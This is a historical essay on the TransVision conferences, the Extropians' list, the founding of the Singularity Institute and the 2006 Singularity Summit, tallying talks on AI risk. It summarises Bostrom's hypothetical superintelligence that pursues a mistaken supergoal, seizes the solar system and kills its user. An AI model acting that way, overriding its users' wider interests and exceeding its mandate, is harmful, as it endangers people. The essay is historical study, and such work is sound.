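# TransVision, the Singularity Summit and the early AI-risk network

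## TransVision, the Extropians and the Singularity Institute

TransVision is a transhumanist conference series. It began in June 1998 in Weesp, a small Dutch town near Amsterdam, and became the regular meeting of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the WTA, now called Humanity+, a few months earlier. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. In a notice for the third meeting, den Otter (1999), in *TransVision 2000 mailing list*, promised discussion of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), life extension, nanotechnology, mind uploading, genetic engineering, smart drugs and "transhuman" music and art. AI and the singularity appeared around the middle of the list.

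The same circle included several people who later worked on the dangers of advanced AI, among them Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men wrote to an email list run by the Extropians, an older transhumanist group based in California.

### The Extropians and their email list

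Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 (Bostrom, 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity and capacity for growth. The group's principles at that time were boundless improvement, self-transformation, self-ownership, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. "Spontaneous order", free-market economists' term for order that nobody plans, gave the movement a libertarian character. More later replaced this principle with "open society".

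AI was on the Extropians' agenda well before TransVision existed. The circular *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) listed developing artificial intelligence among the Institute's goals, along with longer life, better reasoning and moving off the planet. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at the group's second conference, EXTRO-2, in Santa Monica in June 1995. Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular nanotechnology, gave the keynote at EXTRO-3, which drew 165 people to San Jose in August 1997.

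The conferences took place every couple of years, but the email list, which the Extropians started in 1991, was active every day. Bostrom considers the list perhaps the most important thing the Extropy Institute did, and writes that many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist ideas there. He calls the quality of such lists "varied (putting it mildly)", but says the best threads were ahead of anything in print. He remembers Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as being among the more thoughtful regulars.

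### Why Bostrom and Pearce started a second organisation

Pearce had not thought of himself as a transhumanist. In 1995 he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology. A reader told him that this made him a transhumanist. He told Maitreya One (2017), in *Transhumanism 2017*, that he had doubts because he associated the word with "libertarian free-market fundamentalism", the optimism of the Extropians and the American West Coast. In 1997 Bostrom, a graduate student at the London School of Economics, emailed him some sharp questions about the manifesto and won him over. In a joint interview with Lomeña (2007), *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce*, Bostrom said that Pearce had taken him for a big-shot professor and was probably disappointed.

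The WTA was set up as a separate body partly to give a home to all transhumanist groups "across the political spectrum", in Bostrom's words. He and Pearce also wanted to shed the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier transhumanist gatherings. When Bostrom (1998) introduced the WTA on 2 February 1998, in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, he stated a more ambitious mission, "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He also promised to make the public aware of the risks of the new technologies as well as their benefits.

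He made that announcement on the Extropians' list, and the two bodies stayed on good terms. Bostrom brought a draft of the WTA's principles to the list for comment in March 1998, and Max More contributed to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the WTA's long introductory document. A year later, *WTA Update 3* (Bostrom, 1999) advertised the next TransVision and EXTRO conferences to members in the same paragraph. The WTA grew from 120 members in May 1998 to 275 that October and 466 by February 1999. Membership was free, so these figures measure interest more than commitment.

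### Weesp, June 1998

Transcedo, a Dutch transhumanist group, organised the first TransVision. Arjen Kamphuis, a Transcedo member, sent an account, *Transvision '98* (Kamphuis, 1998), to the Extropians' list the day after the event ended. He arrived late at the hotel on the Friday evening and found a room full of people he had never seen but must often have talked to online. He recognised Sandberg from a photograph. There were T-shirts with the slogan "cryonics is cool". The group had a three-course dinner next door, walked through the town and went to a pub with Belgian beer, where they discussed handling the press.

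On Saturday morning another hotel guest asked the attendees whether they were a religious cult. Berrie Staring of Transcedo opened the meeting, and Bostrom followed with a talk on why he had founded the WTA, how it worked and how it would relate to existing groups. He began by asking everyone to close their eyes, recall the greatest moment of their lives and imagine a future that was much better than that and lasted for ever. Kamphuis found the image compelling but the exercise rather "cultish", a reputation Bostrom hoped to lose. After lunch Sandberg spoke on how to lead a transhuman life with existing means, emphasising motivation. Kamphuis then played devil's advocate and explained why he had no plans to sign up for cryonics, which visibly distressed Garret Smyth of the British cryonics group Alcor UK. Smyth replied on Sunday that a cryonics contract was a lottery ticket for immortality,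 and that nobody could win without a ticket.

At the closing session, which was about organisation, participants agreed to meet again in Stockholm a year later, hosted by the Swedish group Aleph. They also agreed to help new groups start in Germany, France and Belgium, write press kits in several languages and better introductions to transhumanism, recruit over the web and look for steadier funding. *WTA Update 2* (Bostrom and Pearce, 1998), a report to members, likewise describes a meeting largely about practical matters and what Europe could add to the movement.

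None of the talks Kamphuis describes was about AI. The closest thing he mentions is a dinner conversation about the latest computer technology, though he slept through the second evening and may have missed more. Subscribers to the list discussed AI more actively at the time, and in September 1998 they spent two weeks arguing about the singularity.

Den Otter called the first two TransVisions "fairly small" gatherings for insiders, and the organisers meant the 2000 London meeting to be more open to the public. From 2003, universities often hosted the conference. The TransVision06 website lists the places and dates up to 2006, with no meeting in 2002. The 2007 meeting was in Chicago.

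- 1998: Weesp, Netherlands, 5–7 June
- 1999: Stockholm, Sweden, 4–6 June
- 2000: London, England, 15–16 July
- 2001: Berlin, Germany, 22–24 June
- 2003: Yale University, United States, 27–29 June
- 2004: University of Toronto, Canada, 6–8 August
- 2005: Caracas, Venezuela, 22–24 July
- 2006: University of Helsinki, Finland, 17–19 August
- 2007: Chicago, United States, July

### The singularity and its vocabulary

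The singularity is a hypothesised point at which smarter-than-human intelligence or accelerating technology transforms human life. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond a certain point. Bostrom notes that by 2005 people often used the word more narrowly, to mean that a self-improving AI would bring radical change within a very short time.

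The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for the narrower prediction in 1965. If someone built a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any feedback process in which an AI improves its own intelligence and so becomes better at improving itself. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

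Some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected that AI would never produce very sudden change. To those who took the idea seriously, the outcome seemed to depend on the machine's goals. An existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do either. The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. Keeping the goals good is the harder requirement, because a system that can rewrite its own design may also be able to rewrite its goals.

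### How the Singularity Institute began

Yudkowsky worked towards founding an institute largely in public. In March 1999 he opened an email list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" (*LIST: Singularitarians*). The list was for practical projects only and barred general debate about the future. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians about the origins of their own institute and of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had set up in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. He wanted to know how many people it had taken to start them, who had paid, and how to incorporate a charity. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know", he wrote, but he asked readers not to take this as a promise.

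He then wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document proposing an institution for reaching the singularity. He posted version 1.0 to the Extropians' list and two others on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4, a discussion list for the most startling ideas about future technology, started in February. A former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that it split from the Extropians' list.

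In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Timelines gives the date as 27 July; an old Wikipedia article on the Institute, which survives in a blog copy titled *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July. According to the Wikipedia article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the Extropians' list after both had taken part in it for several years. The article cites no source for this, so it is weak evidence, but posts from the time fit it well. Both men wrote to the list, and Sabine Atkins introduced herself there that September in *Introducing another Atkins* (Atkins, 2000). She wrote that she had joined the list at the end of 1998, met her husband on it and moved from Germany to the United States in July. She signed as a director of the Singularity Institute and a member of the Extropy Institute, the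 Cryonics Institute and De:Trans, the German transhumanist group that the WTA had welcomed two years before.

Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his technical paper *Coding a Transhuman AI* for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, but TransVision does not appear in any of these accounts of the founding.

The Institute's first purpose was to build a superintelligence. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and leading Extropian, asked on the list whether it meant to study the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, added that another enthusiast, John Smart, was handling the "other stuff", meaning spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences. The Institute's view of conferences had changed by 2006, when the first Singularity Summit met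 at Stanford University.

The Institute's plan already included safety. Its stated mission on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in June 2001 it published Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. But his thinking was still changing, and Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to somewhere between 2000 and 2003. The founders set out in 2000 to build AI quickly and well, not to warn the world about it. Brian Atkins gave the Extropians some credit for the aim of building it well. In October 2000 he wrote in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* (Atkins, 2000) that without the Extropy Institute's discussions AI researchers would be "doing clueless stuff" with a much higher chance of ending badly, though he conceded that they did that anyway. He was writing in a thread about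 money for the Extropy Institute, so some of this may be courtesy.

### Shared seats

Formal ties between the WTA and the Singularity Institute came later. The WTA was loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became its secretary, and the association soon adopted a constitution and incorporated as a non-profit. In April 2003 Hughes sent the Extropians' mailing list the programme for that June's conference, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes 2003). Its note on Yudkowsky lists him as a director of both the Singularity Institute and the WTA. Another speaker, Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, sat on the WTA's board and on the Extropy Institute's executive advisory team.

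The Singularity Institute, in turn, announced an advisory board on 14 October 2004. Its first two members, according to the Wikipedia article, were Bostrom, by then at Oxford, and Christine Peterson of Foresight. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Aubrey de Grey, who worked on ageing at Cambridge, joined before the end of the year. Advisory seats require little work and lend a young charity some standing, so they are better evidence of goodwill than of joint work. The appointments also came late, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing to the same email list since the 1990s.

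The Singularity Institute also sponsored TransVision in Toronto in 2004 and in Caracas in 2005. Two of its advisers, Bostrom and de Grey, then sat with Hughes on the six-person international committee for TransVision06 in Helsinki. The Institute had held its own first Summit three months before that conference opened in August 2006.

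## Who met at TransVision and what they said about AI

Several people who shaped the early discussion of AI risk took part in the TransVision meetings between 1999 and 2007. Bostrom and Sandberg came regularly. Yudkowsky attended in 2003 and spoke in 2007, as did Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente was trying to build human-level AI. Even so, only 11 of the 121 talks on record were about AI, and only two of those dealt with the harm a smarter-than-human AI might do.

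### Counting the talks

In the table below, a talk counts as an AI talk if machine intelligence or machine consciousness was its main subject, or one of two, judging by its title, abstract or an account of it. Talks on mind uploading, brain implants, cyborgs, virtual worlds or accelerating technology in general do not count. An AI talk also counts under "harm" if it discussed, beyond a passing mention, how smarter-than-human AI could turn out badly or how to prevent that.

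| Meeting | Talks on record | On AI | On harm from smarter-than-human AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm 1999 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Participant's report |
| London 2000 | 11 | 1 | 0 | Provisional programme, titles only |
| Berlin 2001 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Advance programme with abstracts |
| Yale 2003 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Advance schedule with abstracts |
| Toronto 2004 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Press report |
| Caracas 2005 | – | – | – | No programme found |
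| Helsinki 2006 | 15 | 1 | 0 | Published abstracts |
| Chicago 2007 | 21 | 3 | 0 | Participants' reports and notes |

These figures are rough. Some talks in the advance programmes may never have taken place, and the Toronto and Chicago rows cover only what attendees chose to write up. Two of the zeros in the harm column are uncertain because only the title of Bostrom's London talk survives, and only a phrase about Yudkowsky's talk in Chicago. If both talks were about danger, the total would rise from two to four.

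### Stockholm and London

The 1999 meeting took place in a former prison that had become a hotel. Sandberg (1999), in *Transhumanists go to jail!*, lists eight talks, on subjects including the internet in Africa and how genetic modification might help bad backs. Sandberg himself spoke about ways to amplify human intelligence, and Bostrom spoke about bioethics. But Sandberg wrote that "the real TransVision was never the seminars" but the conversations in coffee breaks and late at night, which ranged from cryptography to megascale engineering. Bostrom (1999), in *WTA Update 4*, also told members that much of the action was between the presentations. A count of talks leaves out these conversations, and people may well have discussed AI far more over dinner than on stage.

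For the next year's conference in London, Bostrom (2000), in *TVMM*, listed himself for a fifty-minute talk on "The ethics of machine intelligence", the earliest AI talk in the count. Sandberg was to speak on the neuroscience of uploading, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, on his life as a cyborg. The rest of the programme included cryonics, private spacecraft, Plato's *Sophist* and an optional laser-gaming session.

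### Berlin 2001 and "Existential Risks"

The German group De:Trans organised the 2001 meeting. *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin* (Prengel, 2001) announced nine speakers, whose topics were mostly ageing, cryonics, wearable computing and social theory. In May Prengel added a tenth, Peter Houghton, the first person to receive a Jarvik 2000 heart pump (*Peter Houghton @ TransVision 2001*, Prengel, 2001). The announcement lists Bostrom's talk under two titles, "On Extinction Probability of Humanity" and "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". In the abstract Bostrom wrote that whether humanity had a future, and what kind, might depend on how people managed nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

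The talk was based on *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001). On 12 May Bostrom posted a version of the paper that he had already presented at the latest Foresight gathering, with a "spoiler-warning" for anyone going to Berlin, where he would present it again. No report written after the conference confirms that he did, but the talk probably went ahead, since both he and the organiser had announced it. The TransVision audience was at best the second to hear it, and anyone could read the paper online six weeks before the conference.

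The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims could recover). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A disaster that people survive also counts as existential if it leaves them permanently unable to achieve most of what they might have. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

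Bostrom argues that people are badly prepared for such risks because they have learned to handle danger by trial and error. Societies have adjusted after each of many epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, but nobody could adjust after extinction. He also counts a risk as real if people cannot rule it out with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved impossible, but in Bostrom's view the test was an existential risk at the time. On this view, a danger from AI need not be well established before it deserves attention.

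He divides existential disasters into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something more.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthuman life arises, but a very narrow and undesirable one.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

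Bostrom lists the bangs roughly in order of probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and before an engineered virus. The one-paragraph entry uses an example to distinguish a supergoal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from a subgoal, which it pursues only as a means to something else. People normally want a mathematical problem solved for some further purpose, and would not let anyone die for the solution. If the programmers mistakenly make the solution the machine's supergoal, the machine gives no weight to anything else. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked the question.

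The machine in this story has no malice and does what it was told. The story requires a superintelligence that can take over the solar system, and Bostrom says he is assuming that its intellectual advantage would give it that power. He does not argue for the assumption in that paragraph, though much of the later disagreement about AI risk is about it.

### Yale 2003

The first TransVision in North America also had the most AI talks, although its theme was "The Adaptable Human Body: Transhumanism and Bioethics in the 21st Century". About 130 people came. The Center for Genetics and Society described it as an attempt to promote transhumanism among mainstream American scholars and scientists. A Yale bioethics working group on "Artificial Intelligence, Nanotechnology and Transhumanism" co-sponsored the meeting, according to Boing Boing's *Transhumanism bioethics conference* (2003).

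The schedule Hughes circulated that April lists fifty items, counting the opening debate and a shared panel on sport as one each, and five were about AI. Wendell Wallach, a computer consultant who was writing a book on robot morals, planned to argue that increasingly autonomous software and robots would need to be able to make moral decisions. David Calverley, a lawyer, would discuss AI as a legal entity and the strain it would put on the idea of rights. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist known for a quantum theory of consciousness, asked whether a quantum computer could be conscious, and Anatoly Nichvoloda had a theory about the place of human and machine consciousness in the evolution of the universe.

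The fifth speaker was Michael Anissimov, a computer science student of 18 or 19 who volunteered for the Singularity Institute. He expected technology to make smarter-than-human intelligence possible by the middle of the century. He planned to go through the consequences and suggest what transhumanists could do "to raise the probability of a positive outcome". He named no particular danger in his abstract, so counting his talk among those about harm is generous, but he was the only one of the five who proposed to discuss how to make the arrival of a superior intelligence go well.

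Yudkowsky was also scheduled to speak, on "Posthumanity: A Nice Place To Live?" In his abstract, he promised to step outside "the human space" and look at some really big changes. The abstract does not mention AI, so the talk is not in the count, though AI could easily have come up. John Smart, who was about to launch his own conference at Stanford, was to speak on whether accelerating change would ever slow down.

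It is unclear whether Yudkowsky gave his talk. The schedule dates from eleven weeks before the conference, and an account from 2005 credits only Anissimov with speaking there. Reason's eyewitness account, *Making the Future Safe*, shows that Yudkowsky attended the opening debate on whether people should welcome becoming posthuman. George Annas, a professor of health law, wanted a global regulator that would make innovators prove their technology safe before using it. Yudkowsky asked him why he thought government was "good enough to not get us all killed". Annas answered that the world needed a single government, and admitted that this offered no certainty either.

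The question fits Yudkowsky's concern with extinction, but the debate was about genetic engineering. The only remark about dangerous machines in the account came from Annas, an invited critic of transhumanism. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had argued that people or machines made too powerful would endanger humanity and would have to be outlawed or exiled.

At Yale, Bostrom answered the charge that enhancement threatens human dignity rather than returning to existential risk, which suited an audience of bioethicists. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Our Human and Posthuman Dignity* (2015) records the talk as an invited keynote. He mentioned AI as one of several technologies that people saw as a threat to dignity, and gave half a sentence to the possibility of a "species-destroying catastrophe".

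### Toronto and Caracas

George Dvorsky, who organised the 2004 conference at the University of Toronto, chose "Art and Life in the Posthuman Era" as its theme. The main attractions were Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, and the performance artist Stelarc, who brought a huge computer-generated head that answered questions using the chatbot ALICE. In *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence*, Dvorsky (2004) counted about 125 registrants, including journalists, and about 50 more people who came only for Mann and Stelarc. He had hoped for many more. Sandberg, who had been to every TransVision, was more cheerful and remembered when the event was "a bunch of us getting together to chat in a hotel lobby".

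In *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, Bailey (2004) describes six talks, none of which counts as being about AI under the rule above. The economist Robin Hanson came closest, arguing that super-rational posthumans could not "agree to disagree" because they could no longer deceive themselves.

The Singularity Institute, as a sponsor, expected some of its members to attend or speak. *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin (Emerson 2004), advertised the conference and printed an endorsement from Sandberg, who praised the Institute as one of few organisations studying how to design the motivations of intelligent systems. Anissimov had just become the Institute's advocacy director, with the job of representing it at conferences. In the same bulletin, the Institute also stated a policy of not starting any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until it had proved that the result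 would be good for humanity. "Existential risk" is Bostrom's term, and he had announced the Berlin talk three years earlier. The Institute's staff could have picked up the term from his website or an email list as easily as at TransVision.

The 2005 meeting in Caracas had the theme "Transhuman Technologies for the Developing World". The theme does not suggest much attention to AI, but without a programme there is no way to tell how much it received.

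### Helsinki 2006

People who built AI played a large part in the Helsinki conference. Its chair, Ari Heljakka, was developing robot software based on Goertzel's Novamente system, according to the conference's *Speakers* page. The TransVision 2006 website lists Bruce Klein, also of Novamente, as a member of the international committee. Goertzel himself was on the speaker list. The theme, however, was "Emerging Technologies of Human Enhancement", and the talks followed it.

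Only one of the fifteen talks in *Speaker abstracts*, Natasha Vita-More's, centres on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. She proposed to combine it with "neural macrosensing", in which tiny robots would pick up the signals of individual nerve cells. A person could then consult a personal AI "oracle" and might become wiser. She briefly asked how to secure "a cooperative relationship" between the oracle and its owner, and suggested building oracles with keen senses to help them bond quickly with people. The Singularity Institute had been working on a version of that question for years, but Vita-More treated it as a matter of rapport and did not consider what might happen if the relationship failed.

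None of the fifteen abstracts deals with AI risk. Five of the twenty listed speakers, including Goertzel and the Finnish neural-network researcher Harri Valpola, have no abstract, so there was probably more about AI than the abstracts show. Bostrom, who had appeared at the first Singularity Summit that May, spoke in Helsinki about using evolutionary theory to find promising human enhancements. If he gave the Berlin talk, it was his last known TransVision talk on AI or existential risk.

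### Chicago 2007

The Chicago organisers wanted to reach a much larger audience. Under the theme "Transhumanity Saving Humanity: Inner Space to Outer Space", they booked the actors William Shatner and Ed Begley Jr. as keynote speakers, along with Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey. A media advisory (Vita-More 2007, *MEDIA*) listed ageing and medicine for the first day and space for the third. AI was one of seven topics on the second day, along with global warming, sustainable housing and alternative energy.

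The celebrities did not fill the hall. On his blog page *Anders Sandberg wants to emulate your brain*, Dvorsky (2007) judged attendance "well below expectations" and found the number of empty seats disturbing. He blamed public suspicion of transhumanist ideas. The price may also have contributed, since early registration cost $575, compared with $100 to $150 in Toronto.

Three of the talks on record were about AI. Bailey (2007) reports in *Would you give up your immortality to ensure the success of a posthuman world?* that Marvin Minsky thought the field had gone wrong through "physics envy", the search for a few simple principles behind intelligence. Minsky said that people have many ways of thinking and switch when one fails, while most programs have a single strategy and get stuck. He also thought that programs lacked reflection, the brain's ability to notice what its other parts are doing.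 He expected machine descendants of humanity to leave the Earth and spread through the universe, and spoke of this as something to look forward to.

Goertzel wanted to put learning AIs into virtual worlds such as Second Life as pets, perhaps parrots or cats. Human players would teach them, and whatever one pet learned would pass at once to all the others, so with millions of teachers the pets might quickly acquire general intelligence. If an AI shared each new ability with all its copies, it would be hard to correct once it had learned something harmful, but Bailey does not mention any discussion of this problem.

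Yudkowsky was the speaker most likely to have raised the danger from AI, but Dvorsky writes only that Yudkowsky, Minsky and Goertzel "delved into minds and AI's". Bailey does not mention him.

The clearest recorded warning about AI came in a talk on nanotechnology by Philippe van Nedervelde of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks. According to Cannon's notes, *TransVision Thursday Afternoon Session 2* (2007), he listed the chance that AI's emergence "could go wrong" alongside asteroids, gamma-ray bursts, a rogue black hole, unfriendly aliens, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and nanotechnological weapons. The remedies in the notes are general, such as monitoring people's mental health to catch the lone individual who might use such a weapon. Bostrom, by contrast, had explained in 2001 how an AI might come to do harm.

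Two other talks touched on machine intelligence. Sandberg set out what it would take to emulate a human brain on a computer, which he thought might happen between 2020 and 2060. Kurzweil closed the conference with his case for the singularity and predicted that AI would be everywhere by 2030. He said that he usually had to explain accelerating change to audiences but that this group was different (Cannon, 2007, *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil*).

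### First meetings

Two people listed on the same programme may not have met there, or may have met before. Sandberg wrote that "plenty of net.acquaintances" first saw each other in person in Stockholm, much as Kamphuis had found in Weesp, but he named none of them. The participants' reports identify the people in only a few first meetings, and the fullest account is Dvorsky's of meeting Minsky in Chicago. Minsky nodded silently when Dvorsky introduced himself and praised his work, and began to talk only when Dvorsky brought up why we see no alien civilisations. In their accounts, neither Dvorsky nor Sandberg mentions a collaboration on AI safety that began at one of these meetings.

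Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both at Yale in 2003, but there is no account of them first meeting there. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Minsky all spoke in Chicago, but there is no record of what they said to each other.

The working relationship that TransVision most plausibly helped is the one between Bostrom and Sandberg. Both attended the meetings in Weesp and Stockholm, were due to speak in London and Berlin, and took part in Toronto. By the time of the Helsinki meeting, Bostrom was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sandberg was a research associate there. Few other people in the movement had been to as many conferences together, but both were also on the Extropians' list and might have become colleagues anyway.

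## How the Singularity Summit took over the discussion of AI

The Singularity Summit owed less to TransVision than to two series of meetings in California: the Foresight Institute's gatherings for its supporters and John Smart's conference on accelerating change at Stanford University. Before the first Summit in May 2006, the Singularity Institute had presented its ideas at Foresight, hired one of Smart's organisers and moved to Silicon Valley.

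### Foresight and Accelerating Change

Yudkowsky had written for a Foresight gathering before the Singularity Institute existed. A special interest group met to discuss the singularity at Foresight's spring 2001 gathering in Palo Alto, according to the old Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*. Bostrom also took "Existential Risks" to Foresight before taking it to Berlin.

In 2003 Yudkowsky gave Foresight's supporters a talk on seed AI, meaning an AI intelligent enough to improve its own design. He argued that it would create order in a new way, with intelligence building on intelligence. Until then, he said, evolution had been the main source of order, and humans were a peculiar case in between, because they were intelligent but built by evolution. The edited transcript is titled "Why We Need Friendly AI". Anissimov spoke at TransVision at Yale the same year, so the Institute was using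 both platforms.

Smart held his first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford from 12 to 14 September 2003, and about 300 people came. His vice-president, Tyler Emerson, offered subscribers to the SL4 list a discount on the $395 ticket. *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003) listed Kurzweil, Drexler, Peterson, Bostrom and Goertzel among the speakers.

The conference was about acceleration in general, despite Emerson's billing. Smart thought that stars, genes, cultures and technologies had each produced something that changed faster than they did. *Technological Acceleration* (Emerson, 2003) announced the opening debates that August. In them, Kurzweil faced two critics. Michael Denton, a biologist, suspected that living proteins had properties no machine could reproduce. Ilkka Tuomi, who studied innovation, thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer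 power, rested partly on bad data. The advertised topics included artificial general intelligence, venture capital and world peace, but not Friendly AI.

In 2000 Brian Atkins was content to leave conferences to Smart. Then, in March 2004, Emerson, one of Smart's organisers, became executive director of the Singularity Institute, with instructions to raise money and build a larger community around Friendly AI.

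### Silicon Valley and Peter Thiel

Emerson took over a very small charity. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) asked for donors to match gifts of up to $10,000 towards "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The largest donation of the previous two months had been $7,000. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived.

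Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital, changed the scale of the Singularity Institute's fundraising. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and they gave enough to reach that limit. He joined the advisory board on 13 February, according to Timelines, three months before the Summit.

*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, gave Emerson much of the credit for winning Thiel over. Emerson wrote in to share the credit, saying that the Institute's aims and "especially" Yudkowsky's work had impressed Thiel. He did not mention TransVision.

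### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The first Summit was a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. The host was the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about language, information and intelligence in people and machines. A month beforehand, Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to the Extropians' list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the WTA that two freshmen had started in 2004.

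The organisers announced a question for each of nine speakers:

- **Nick Bostrom:** Will superintelligence help to reduce existential risks, such as war or terrorism with nanotechnology?
- **Cory Doctorow**, a science-fiction novelist: Will technology serve us or control us?
- **Eric Drexler:** Will nanoscale manufacturing feed on itself and drive accelerating change?
- **Douglas Hofstadter**, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: How likely is a network of "superminds" to eclipse or absorb us within a few decades?
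- **Ray Kurzweil:** Will the singularity come gradually or rapidly, and how will humans stay in control?
- **Max More:** Will our emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with our cognitive abilities?
- **Christine Peterson:** How can humanity and the biosphere get through the singularity safely?
- **Sebastian Thrun**, director of Stanford's AI laboratory: How does AI compare with human skill, after the desert race that his team's robot car had won?
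- **Eliezer Yudkowsky:** How can we shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit?

About half of these questions are about control or safety, a far larger share than on any TransVision programme. The organisers also invited doubters. The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke from Maine through a life-size 3D display. Hofstadter said he would be very surprised if anything like the singularity happened in the next 100 to 200 years, according to *The Year Was 2006*, an AI-assisted essay from Short Distance Ahead. But he thought scientists would be "hugely irresponsible" not to look into it.

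The Institute's attitude to the singularity confused some people. In the comments on the Fight Aging! post, a reader called Kip quoted its website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". He asked why people who feared a disaster would want to hasten it. Someone replying for the Institute said that parts of the site were four or five years out of date, and that Kip should read "Friendly AI" wherever he saw "singularity". The Institute was not confident that an intelligence explosion would go well. By the time of the first Summit, then, it wanted to present itself as a safety organisation, though its website still stated its goals from 2000.

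### Who started it and how many came

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Singularity University (2012), which later bought the conference, credited the Singularity Institute at the top of its announcement and Kurzweil and Thiel further down. Emerson told the press in 2007, "I have created the summit". Yet in April 2006 he had objected when Fight Aging! called the Institute the main force behind the event. He wrote that the description was "partially accurate", but that the summit was a Stanford event which the Symbolic Systems Program was organising.

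Stanford was the formal host in 2006, but the Institute probably did much of the work, since its own Emerson was the first press contact and moderated the day with Thiel. Emerson had a reason to stress Stanford's part, because a university gave the subject a respectability that his charity could not. Thiel and Kurzweil contributed their names and their organisations' sponsorship. The Institute was in charge from 2007. Emerson left in early 2009 and appears in neither later list of founders, though he has as good a claim as anyone on them.

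The hall was probably close to full, with at most about 1,800 people in it. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006) gave that figure for the seating, and a commenter there said the organisers had just offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list to respond. A Short Distance Ahead gives the attendance as "more than two thousand" without a source. Even 900 people would have been several times the turnout at TransVision at Yale or in Toronto.

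### Bostrom's two talks

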